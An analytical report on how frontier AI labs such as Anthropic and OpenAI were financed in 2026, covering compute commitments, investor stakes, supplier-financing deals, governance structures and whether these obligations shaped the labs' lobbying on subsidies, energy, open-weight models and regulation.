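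Congress could avoid most of the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop when their models crossed certain thresholds of ability. Felstead argues that obeying such a law would not be a conspiracy. This supports Ferguson's suspicion somewhat, since labs that got the regulation they ask for would have much less need of an exemption. But Congress may take years to pass such a law, and a lab that fears a disaster within months could sincerely want permission to act in the meantime.

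In his November essay, Amodei moved towards a legal requirement. He rejects stopping AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes legislation requiring risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability for harm. Those terms would not suit a company looking for legal cover, but a speed limit set by Congress could still protect the leading companies if it also held back the ones behind them.

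## How are the frontier labs financed, and what have they promised to pay?

A lab that slows down still has to pay for the computing power it has reserved. By early November 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts and leases worth about $895 billion, roughly 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI had signed for about $730 billion. Both companies rely on investors to help them pay, and several of those investors also sell them chips or computing power.

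Anthropic's finances are much better documented than OpenAI's because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. American companies must file a prospectus, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission before they go public. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October and amended it several times before the sale.

### How Anthropic raised its money

According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by late October and still held $131 billion of it. It had therefore used up only about $10 billion of its investors' money.

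Most of that money came from selling preferred shares, which are paid out before ordinary shares if the company fails or is sold, and which usually convert to ordinary shares when it goes public. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes two such deals from the spring of 2026, in which Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares and Amazon about $5 billion. Google also promised up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030 if Anthropic met revenue targets and certain terms in its computing contracts. Amazon promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as computing capacity under its contracts with Anthropic reached agreed levels.

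Amazon's earlier investments in Anthropic were convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon invested $8 billion this way between 2023 and 2025. Because the notes can become shares, their value rose with Anthropic's. According to the same paper, Anthropic valued the notes still outstanding on 30 September at $130.5 billion, while Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion.

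Anthropic had to record the increase in the notes' value as a non-cash charge, which came to $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its net loss for the period was about $104 billion, but its operating loss, which excludes this charge, was about $1.3 billion. The other shareholders still bear a real cost, because they own a smaller part of the company once Amazon's notes become shares.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, describes a plan to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The company sold 980 million at $83, raising about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported. The shares rose 17 percent on their first day, valuing Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion. Anthropic had also arranged to sell $26 billion of shares privately, including about $10 billion to Google.

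Before the sale, Anthropic projected that Amazon would end up with 14.7 percent of the company and Google 13.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). At the first day's closing price, those stakes would be worth about $257 billion and $240 billion. Their agreements with Anthropic limit Amazon to 12 percent and Google to 14.99 percent, but each can waive its own limit.

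### What Anthropic owes, and when

A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing capacity for years ahead, often whether or not the customer uses it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that "substantially all" of the $895.4 billion is for computing and infrastructure. That total includes contracts signed after the end of September.

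The table shows the largest items with known terms. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the figures for the three cloud companies, and Zinner gives those for SpaceXAI and the extra Google chips. The Broadcom lease comes from a Reuters report published by KSL, *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Period | Can Anthropic cancel? |
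|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Only for a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Broadcom (chip lease) | 125.2 | Five years | Only on default |
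| SpaceXAI | Up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google chips from several suppliers | 125 to 150 (estimate) | 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery |

The $895.4 billion excludes the last row. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts all estimated computing payments outside that total at $150 billion to $175 billion.

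About $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic can cover that with the $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September, before the share sale. The other $826 billion, approximately, falls due later, over about two decades. The share sale and the private placement together raised roughly $100 billion, about a ninth of the total commitments, so Anthropic will have to pay for most of them from future revenue or new financing.

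Roughly half of Anthropic's disclosed commitments are hard to escape. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tracked $671.5 billion of these commitments, classing $441.7 billion as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. It did not cover the remaining $224 billion, so the non-cancelable share could be higher.

The headline total of $120.5 billion for Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI overstates what Anthropic is committed to pay. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running in December 2026. The periods in which it cannot cancel end in January and March 2027. If it gave notice as soon as it could, it would be out of the contracts by about the end of June, having paid at most about $22 billion from December onwards. SpaceXAI can cancel on the same terms, which could leave Anthropic short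 of computing power.

The cloud contracts are much stricter, because Anthropic has to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon. Sean calculates that the minimums for the three cloud companies average about $34 billion a year. If Anthropic's revenue fell to half its third-quarter pace, those minimums would use up all of it before Anthropic paid salaries or any other supplier.

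Anthropic accepts these terms because each unit of computing costs more when rented at short notice. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, even though revenue rose 47 percent to $17 billion. It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented under short-term contracts, along with a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Under long contracts, however, Anthropic must pay even if demand is lower than expected.

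Anthropic has also been signing these contracts quickly. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that a draft prospectus seen by Reuters in September included at least $518 billion of planned spending, about 80 percent of it non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Within about five weeks the disclosed total was more than 70 percent higher, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same contracts.

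Some of the suppliers depend heavily on Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors compared the average yearly value of each contract with the supplier's revenue. Anthropic's payments would equal about 1.5 percent of revenue at Amazon, 4 percent at Alphabet (Google's parent), 39 percent at Broadcom and 63 percent at SpaceX. At Nscale, a young data-centre company, they would be about 23 times current revenue, so it might not survive losing Anthropic as a customer.

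### One circular deal, step by step

In supplier financing, a supplier lends to or invests in a customer, who then buys from the supplier. People often call such deals circular because some of the supplier's money returns to it as revenue. Broadcom, which has developed several generations of AI chips with Google, has made two linked deals of this kind with Anthropic.

The larger one is a $63 billion deal announced in Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). It works as follows:

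1. Banks and investment firms finance a new company that exists only for this deal.
2. The new company buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom.
3. It leases the equipment to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027.
4. Anthropic pays rent, which the new company can use to repay its lenders.
5. Broadcom supports the equipment's future value, up to the amount of the senior loans, which have first claim on the equipment.

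Broadcom therefore makes its sale without Anthropic having to fund the purchase itself, and the lenders take less risk because Broadcom shares it. The senior loans total about $43.5 billion, according to the Korean journalist 황 (2026), who cites Reuters in *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원*.

If demand for AI falls short, Anthropic still owes the rent, so its shareholders lose first. If Anthropic cannot pay, the new company can try to lease the chips to someone else or sell them. Suppose the new company still owes the full $63 billion and the chips sell for only $30 billion. The senior lenders would take all of that and still be owed $13.5 billion, which Broadcom would have to pay if its support works as a full guarantee. Blackstone and any other investors repaid after the senior lenders would lose their entire $19.5 billion. Broadcom has not published the conditions for its support, so its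 share of the loss could be smaller.

A slump deep enough to stop Anthropic paying rent would probably also reduce the price of used AI chips, so Broadcom would owe money just as its own sales were falling. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, has warned that several large deals of this kind in quick succession could make Broadcom's finances riskier.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards the rent on chips that Anthropic leases from Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Anthropic gives Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of some of the rent, and receives no cash. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. Interest compounds quarterly, so a $1 billion note at 9 percent would grow to about $1.56 billion in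 five years.

The notes could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion lease and could also convert into Anthropic shares. They would help Anthropic through a temporary shortage of cash but might not in a crisis, because certain defaults would make much of the lease due immediately and restrict Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. Anthropic disclosed that Broadcom's double role creates "potential conflicts of interest".

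A supplier's sales to a customer it finances are weaker evidence of demand than sales to a customer that pays from its own earnings. The revenue is still real, and if enough people pay to use Claude, Anthropic can pay its rent and everyone gets their money back. In August 2026, Nvidia announced a plan to raise more than $500 billion from six financial firms that would judge the value of AI equipment for themselves. That plan would leave more of the risk with the investors, and less with the chip maker, than Broadcom's deal does.

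### OpenAI's owners and contracts

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a subsidiary that limited investors' profits. In October 2025 it replaced that subsidiary with OpenAI Group, a company with ordinary shares and no limit on profits. OpenAI announced at the time that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

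In February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Amazon was to pay $15 billion at first and the rest only if OpenAI met certain conditions. By the end of March the funding round had grown to $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, they would make up about 14 percent of the company. Microsoft's stake would have shrunk to about 23 percent and the foundation's to about 22 percent, while SoftBank's would have grown from about 11 percent to about 13 percent. The round would have given Amazon about 6 percent and Nvidia 3 or 4 percent.

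AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI. About $300 billion is with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, which secured its contract as part of the restructuring. The tracker lists $248 billion for Amazon from OpenAI and Anthropic together. Anthropic accounts for $110 billion of that, which leaves about $138 billion from OpenAI. These are face values and include some upper limits that OpenAI may never reach. Most of the contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the total OpenAI would owe if it needed less computing power.

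Larger figures for OpenAI often include plans as well as contracts. In November 2025 Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, nearly twice the tracker's total a year later. Some of OpenAI's agreements with chip makers state the quantity of chips in gigawatts of electric power and have no published price. The $500 billion Stargate project is a building plan, and OpenAI expects to share the costs with SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX, so it does not owe the full sum.

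A letter of intent is weaker still, because it describes a deal the parties hope to make but usually does not oblige them to make it. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed one for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips. Five months later, Nvidia committed $30 billion instead.

OpenAI's partners do much of the borrowing behind its computing. Oracle needs data centres before it can serve OpenAI, so it borrows to equip them or rents them from developers who have borrowed to build them. Some of this debt is in bonds, which are loans that investors can trade, and Oracle sold $18 billion of them in September 2025 alone. Oracle expects to repay its lenders partly from OpenAI's payments, but it must repay them even if OpenAI does not pay. Losses from weak demand could therefore reach pension funds and insurers that have never bought shares in an AI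 lab.

OpenAI may also go public. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially filed draft paperwork, but it had not chosen a date and warned that "it may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were working on the share sale (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). OpenAI had not published a prospectus by mid-November.

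### How Google and Meta pay

Google and Meta finance AI largely from advertising, and Google also from its cloud business. According to their annual results for 2025, the operations of Alphabet, Google's parent, brought in about $165 billion in cash, and the company spent $91 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets. Meta's operations brought in about $116 billion, and it spent $72 billion on such assets. AIStockWire counts $65.2 billion of signed computing contracts for Meta, less than a tenth of OpenAI's total, partly because Meta builds much of its own capacity.

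Google and Meta have also borrowed. In 2025 Meta arranged for outside investors to own 80 percent of a data centre in Louisiana that Meta will rent. It promised to cover part of their loss if it leaves early and the site has fallen in value, much as Broadcom did for its lenders. If AI disappoints, Google and Meta would have wasted a great deal of money but could keep paying their bills from advertising, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have no other large business. Google would also lose money on its Anthropic shares and might not collect everything that Anthropic owes it.

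### Who can overrule whom

Amazon and Google were set to own more than a quarter of Anthropic between them after the share sale, but their shares generally carry no votes. The company's seven founders jointly control a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, so outside investors cannot outvote them on those matters, however much of the company they buy. The special share gives the founders no claim on profits. Its terms first appeared in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

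The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, generally elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. It is therefore a check on the founders mainly when many of the staff agree with it. Employees vote through a special class of stock, which they lose if they join a competitor. Mowshowitz adds that the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left. He thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

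Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty legally allows the directors to delay a profitable model but seldom requires them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so a member of the public harmed by a model could not sue under it.

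Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called this status a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is at least as strong. OpenAI Group is also a public benefit corporation, and the foundation appoints its directors and can remove them. OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. A committee of the foundation can stop a release. The arrangement's weak point is the foundation's independence from the company. After the restructuring, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors would mostly have been overruling their own decisions. The foundation also owns a large stake in OpenAI, which loses value if a safety decision reduces the company's sales.

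Investors without votes can still put pressure on a lab. Google can hold back some of the financing it has promised if Anthropic misses its revenue targets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of Anthropic's computing power and compete with its models. Their online marketplaces also handled about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic told investors that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. But Amazon would probably lose more than it gained by endangering Anthropic. It valued its stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it.

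## Do financing commitments change what the labs ask of government?

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to pay for computing power years before they can know how much their customers will want. A company with such bills loses more from policies that cut its sales and gains more from policies that make electricity or credit cheaper. OpenAI has asked for public help with both, but it started asking before it signed some of its largest contracts. Anthropic's requests are harder to explain this way, because it took on hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments while asking for rules that could delay its own models.

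### What fixed payments do to a lab's interests

Suppose a lab takes in $100 billion a year and spends $70 billion on computing and $10 billion on everything else. It then loses a fifth of its sales. The table shows the effect on its profit, in billions of dollars, under three kinds of computing contract.

| | Before the loss | All computing fixed | Half fixed | Cost falls with use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
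| Revenue | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Computing | 70 | 70 | 63 | 56 |
| Other costs | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Profit | 20 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

A lab with fixed computing contracts loses a dollar of profit for each dollar of lost sales, while a lab whose computing costs fall with use loses only 30 cents. Preventing a $20 billion drop in annual sales is therefore worth $20 billion a year to the first lab and $6 billion to the second. Anthropic's payments for the year after September 2026 slightly exceed its annualized revenue, so it needs growth or investors' money to cover them.

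Fixed contracts also magnify gains. If sales rose by a fifth and the lab had spare capacity to meet the demand, its profit would reach $40 billion with fixed contracts and $26 billion with flexible ones. A lab with fixed contracts is therefore likely to want steady demand, for example from long-term government purchases, and to resist rules that delay its products.

A lab with such commitments should also want cheap power. It gains immediately if it pays its own electricity bill, but only when it signs its next contract if it rents computing at a fixed price. A 10-gigawatt data centre running at full power for a year uses 87.6 billion kilowatt-hours, so each cent off the price per kilowatt-hour saves $876 million a year. Quick permits matter most to whoever has borrowed to build. At 9 percent interest, the rate on Broadcom's notes to Anthropic, a one-year delay to a $10 billion project costs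 $900 million in interest. A public guarantee would lower the interest rate, because the government would repay lenders if the borrower couldn't.

Fixed payments give a lab more reason to fear losing customers, but not to fear having to match a lower price. Suppose a rival forces the lab to cut its prices by a fifth, but the lab keeps all its customers. It still needs all $70 billion of computing, so its profit falls to zero under any of the three contracts. Fixed payments also help the lab compete on price, because serving one more customer with computing power it has already paid for costs almost nothing. Both points weaken the case for expecting such a lab to want fewer low-priced rivals.

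### The backstop dispute

In November 2024, a year before the word "backstop" caused the company any trouble, OpenAI (2024) published an infrastructure blueprint with a proposal headed "Government backstops for high-value AI public works". The government would promise to buy energy, or reduce lenders' risk in other ways, so that private investors would pay for expensive power projects.

In the March 2025 submission that also criticised DeepSeek, Lehane extended the idea to data centres. He supported government "offtake and guarantees" (offtake is a promise to buy what a project produces), along with tax credits, loans and other "credit enhancement" (anything that makes a loan safer for the lender). He argued that building data centres took a lot of capital, especially for newcomers competing with the established cloud companies. This is a fair point, given Google's advertising profits. Park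 (2025), who ran OpenAI's policy work in the United States and Canada, repeated the request to the Energy Department in May.

On 27 October 2025 Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House again. His main financial request concerned the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit Congress had created to bring chip factories to the United States. He wanted Congress to extend it to AI servers, AI data centres and parts for the electricity grid, which he said would "lower the effective cost of capital". He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of things like transformers and copper, but not for data centres.

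Nine days later OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal event that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance its chips. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government “backstop* (2025) gives a transcript, in which Friar spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", and said it would cut the cost of borrowing and increase the loan-to-value ratio, the share of a purchase that lenders will cover. If lenders cover 60 percent of the price of chips, a company with $10 billion of its own can buy $25 billion worth. If a guarantee raises that share to 90 percent, the same $10 billion buys $100 billion worth, and taxpayers bear much of the loss if the borrower fails.

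Friar backtracked the same day, saying that the word "backstop" had muddied the point. The next day Altman wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories. In the same post, he suggested that governments could build and own computing capacity for their own use, according to the Indian technology site CIOL (2025). He added that OpenAI should fail if it made mistakes it could not fix.

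Altman's denial is consistent with the October letter, which asked for no guarantees for data centres. It is harder to reconcile with the March submission, in which Lehane asked for credit enhancement to help pay for AI infrastructure, which is what Friar described. The "guarantees" in that submission could be read as promises to buy computing power, because Lehane wrote that they would assure markets of demand. Even so, OpenAI had evidently supported something like a backstop, at least in general terms, and dropped the idea once it attracted attention.

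Altman repeated OpenAI's request for the tax credit on 7 November, the day after his denial, according to LexisNexis' *OpenAI’s Altman urges U.S. to expand Chips Act tax credit*, a republished Reuters report. The credit could easily cost taxpayers more than a guarantee would. Congress had raised it that summer to 35 percent of a qualifying investment, so a $100 billion data centre that qualified in full would receive $35 billion whether or not it succeeded. If the government instead guaranteed $100 billion of loans, with a 10 percent chance of default and half the money recoverable, its average loss would be $5 billion. Data centre owners would claim the credit, and OpenAI mostly rents, so it might benefit only to the extent that owners passed the saving on in lower rents.

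In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself so closely to the government and the economy that officials would have to rescue it. She was right about the tax credit, but she overstated the October letter when she wrote that OpenAI wanted loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act to prop up its data centres. That letter proposed using the act for manufacturers and raw materials.

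Senator Elizabeth Warren's broader worry applies whatever OpenAI intended. If a lab's failure would bankrupt its suppliers and hurt their lenders, a future government might rescue it without having promised to, even though Altman has said OpenAI should be allowed to fail. Lenders who expect a rescue will charge less interest today. Her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026) says the White House never answered her letter.

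### What OpenAI asked for on energy, and what the government gave

Most of the October letter concerned electricity. Lehane wanted a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. In 2024 the United States added 51 gigawatts and China added 429. The target was ten times the size of OpenAI's Stargate building plan, so most of the new power would have gone to other users. Lehane also asked for faster environmental reviews, federal loans for transmission lines and quicker grid connections for data centres that agree to use less power when demand peaks. Agreeing to use less power is a real concession from a company whose computing bills are fixed.

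These requests are for subsidies and faster construction rather than market protection. A wider tax credit would help Google, Meta and any newcomer that built a data centre, and cheap power would help everyone who uses it. Stigler would have expected a powerful industry to ask for limits on entry instead.

It got little of the money. Leddy, in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*, reports that in November 2026 the tax credit was still due to expire on schedule, although the leaders of the Senate Finance Committee had called for an extension. There is no sign that Congress added data centres to it. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) regards even the existing credit as a subsidy for data centres and wants Congress to let it lapse.

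The administration did more on the grid. In July 2026 it approved a $3.26 billion loan for roughly 100 transmission projects in Texas. *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid* (Patteson, 2026) links the loan to demand from data centres. Lehane had asked for loans of this kind, but the sum is less than half a percent of OpenAI's signed computing contracts, and many other customers in Texas will use the lines. The Energy Department had already proposed standard federal rules for connecting large users to the grid. Lehane's October letter cannot have caused that proposal, which came out the week before, though OpenAI's earlier requests might have contributed.

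The largest prize was a site in southern Ohio, where SoftBank's energy subsidiary is developing a 10-gigawatt project. The US government controls the power, which Japan is funding under a trade deal. *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide who would get the power. OpenAI was among the most interested companies, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to Lutnick. Allocating scarce power is closer to market protection than a general tax credit is, because rivals can't use the power that one lab receives. It also gives every lab a reason to stay on good terms with the official who decides.

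By then OpenAI was negotiating a backstop of about $250 billion for the Ohio site with Nvidia rather than the government. As an unprofitable private company, OpenAI had no investment-grade credit rating, so the developer could borrow more cheaply with Nvidia's support. The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), which gives the sum in Singapore dollars, reports that the deal would also help secure long-term demand for Nvidia's chips. A company that can get a guarantee from its supplier has less need of one from taxpayers, which may partly explain why OpenAI's public requests changed. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* describes OpenAI's April 2026 paper on industrial policy as being about sharing the gains from AI through measures such as tax reform and a four-day week.

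Public anger about data centres had also made subsidies harder to ask for. In September 2026 the House overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centres the full cost of their electricity (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). A Senate Democrat then blocked it for not going far enough (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*, 2026). In October, Congress was examining Meta's data-centre credits (Wu, *Meta data center credits draw congressional scrutiny*, 2026). By then, politicians of both parties were discussing how to make data centres pay more.

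### Do cheap open-weight models deter investment?

If labs with large commitments fear cheap rivals, one might expect them to tell officials that free models discourage investment in AI. Dean Ball of OpenAI made roughly this argument in his post about Kimi K3. The argument is sound, within limits. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion developing a model, which then earns $1.5 billion a month above its running costs until an equally good free model appears. If that takes seven months, the lab earns $10.5 billion, slightly more than it spent. If it takes four months, the lab earns $6 billion and loses $4 billion. The British estimate is that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, so on these assumptions a small change in the lag determines whether the lab recovers its investment.

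The example assumes that customers leave as soon as a free model arrives, but so far they haven't. The Axios article *Anthropic's lonely island* reported in July 2026, soon after K3's release, that businesses were still paying premium prices for Anthropic's models. Four months later, investors bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares. We can't know how much they would have invested without K3, but its release did not stop them from investing.

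Free models also encourage other investment, such as in chips to run them. As Axios points out, restricting open models could make AI more expensive and limit its adoption, which might eventually hurt the closed labs too. If free models did slow spending at the frontier, people who think the frontier is moving too fast would see that as an advantage. Altman and Amodei have both supported efforts to pace AI development, so it would be awkward for them to complain about it.

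The public record does not show a frontier lab giving officials this argument as a reason to restrict open-weight models. Lehane's case against DeepSeek in March 2025 rested on security and privacy. He called the choice between open and closed models a false one and wrote that "we need both". In the same document, he used an argument about investment to ask for public finance. He said hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting and would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party without quick action. Amodei's statement of July 2026 rejected a ban. Ball addressed his post to the public. Lab representatives may have gone further in private meetings, but a document or a named witness would be needed to support that claim.

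### Which positions came first?

OpenAI asked for energy backstops in November 2024, two months before it announced the Stargate plan and almost a year before it signed its $250 billion contract with Microsoft. In March 2025, Anthropic asked for chip controls, government testing and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Its large minimum commitments to Google and Amazon began only in April and May 2026. These later contracts cannot be the reason the companies adopted those positions.

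The lab may still have adopted these positions because of contracts it planned to sign, since a lab that expects to need ten gigawatts wants cheap power as much as one that has already ordered it. But the dates do show that the labs turned to the government before their bills became alarming.

Some positions did change later. OpenAI's request for tax credits became more specific in October 2025, as its commitments grew towards the $1.4 trillion that Altman announced the following month. This timing fits the prediction. Its retreat from licensing is weaker evidence, because it had already asked for a voluntary scheme in March 2025. In July 2026, weeks after filing draft paperwork for a share sale, OpenAI signed the open letter in defence of open-weight models. A company worried about its margins might have been expected not to sign, although signing did not stop OpenAI from seeking limits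 on Chinese models.

Anthropic moved toward supporting stricter regulation, the opposite of what one would expect from its contracts. In July 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047 as then drafted. In June 2026, weeks after its large commitments to Google and Amazon began, it asked for mandatory tests and a government power to block releases. It did not soften those requests as its share sale approached. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) cites a Politico report of 16 October, ten days before Anthropic's prospectus became public, that the company was privately promoting its own bill in Congress. Under that bill, the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people.

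The prospectus sounds more cautious than Amodei's essays. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used it to play down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he notes that the company would pace development only if the whole industry did. Anthropic had set much the same condition in June, so its tone changed more than its position. It then delayed its next training run on its own, which went further than the prospectus suggested. But it announced this 11 days after its shares began trading, so the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have risked during the sale.

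These dates cannot show that financing caused any of the changes. The labs' contracts and requests have both grown because AI has become more capable, and would have done so even if neither affected the other. Donald Trump also took office in January 2025, and his administration favoured data centres and disliked licensing, which gave every lab a reason to ask for more data centres and less licensing. The requests could also have led to the contracts, since a company that expects government help with electricity will sign larger ones. A better test would follow a lab whose contracts changed while its technology and the government stayed the same, but that has not happened yet. Internal documents connecting a request to a contract would be better evidence still.

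### Positions that could cost Anthropic money

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its positions on regulation and safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, lists some of the forms this could take, including investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for staff. The company said it expected to continue its advocacy anyway. It also conceded that the rules it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors", which is the opposite of what a company seeking market protection would want.

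This is modest evidence of sincerity. Companies list as many risks as they can in a prospectus because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. A company that privately expected testing rules to burden its rivals could also truthfully write that the rules "could" slow its own growth. Lansing adds that openness about danger is good publicity, since it makes Anthropic look trustworthy to a suspicious public. The filing is better evidence that Anthropic kept to its position while investors were deciding how much to pay for its shares.

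According to Stanciuc, Anthropic warned that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could attract antitrust scrutiny. Because Anthropic depends on its suppliers for money and computing power, it has reason to stay on good terms with the administration that could challenge those deals, yet the two have been in conflict for much of 2026.

The most expensive conflict is with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to give the military permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had violated the company's right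 to free speech by retaliating against it. In September a divided appeals court upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic's direct loss was relatively small, because its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, a little over 2 percent of its annualized revenue at the end of 2025. The label could cost much more, because it may discourage private customers. Anthropic warned investors that some customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, and that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide. Anthropic could have avoided all this by accepting the Pentagon's terms, and the dispute involved no rule that would hamper its competitors.

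Taking such a position can also bring in money, since some employees and customers may prefer a company that refuses to help with surveillance. According to Axios, the stubbornness that isolated Anthropic also helped it take the lead. The company's valuation reached $965 billion in May, three months after the blacklisting. Investors evidently did not regard the dispute as ruinous, although the company might have been worth more without it.

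Anthropic's refusal also came before its largest contracts, when losing a customer did less damage to its profits. Its decision to keep fighting in court is a better test of whether fixed payments have made it more compliant. By September it owed Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not the government bought from it again, and it still asked for the rehearing.

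## Do a company's income and investors predict its policy positions?

Anthropic has defended several positions that one would not expect from its contracts, and comparing it with other companies shows whether it is an exception. In July 2026, while companies were deciding whether to sign the open letter on open-weight models, Axios wrote that how a company makes money "can help predict its position on open-weight AI".

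The table covers eight companies and four issues. A dash marks a missing entry, but the company may still have a stake in the issue or an opinion on it.

| Company | Main AI income | Stakes in other labs | Open-weight models | Chip exports to China | Preemption of state laws | Mandatory testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed models (Jul 2026) | – | Signed letter (Jul 2026) | Its trade group opposes new limits (Sep 2026) | For (Mar 2025) | For, with no power to block (Jun 2026) |
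| Anthropic | Closed models (Jul 2026) | – | Did not sign, but opposes a ban (Jul 2026) | For tighter limits (Nov 2025, Sep 2026) | Mostly against (Nov 2026) | For, with a power to block (Jun 2026) |
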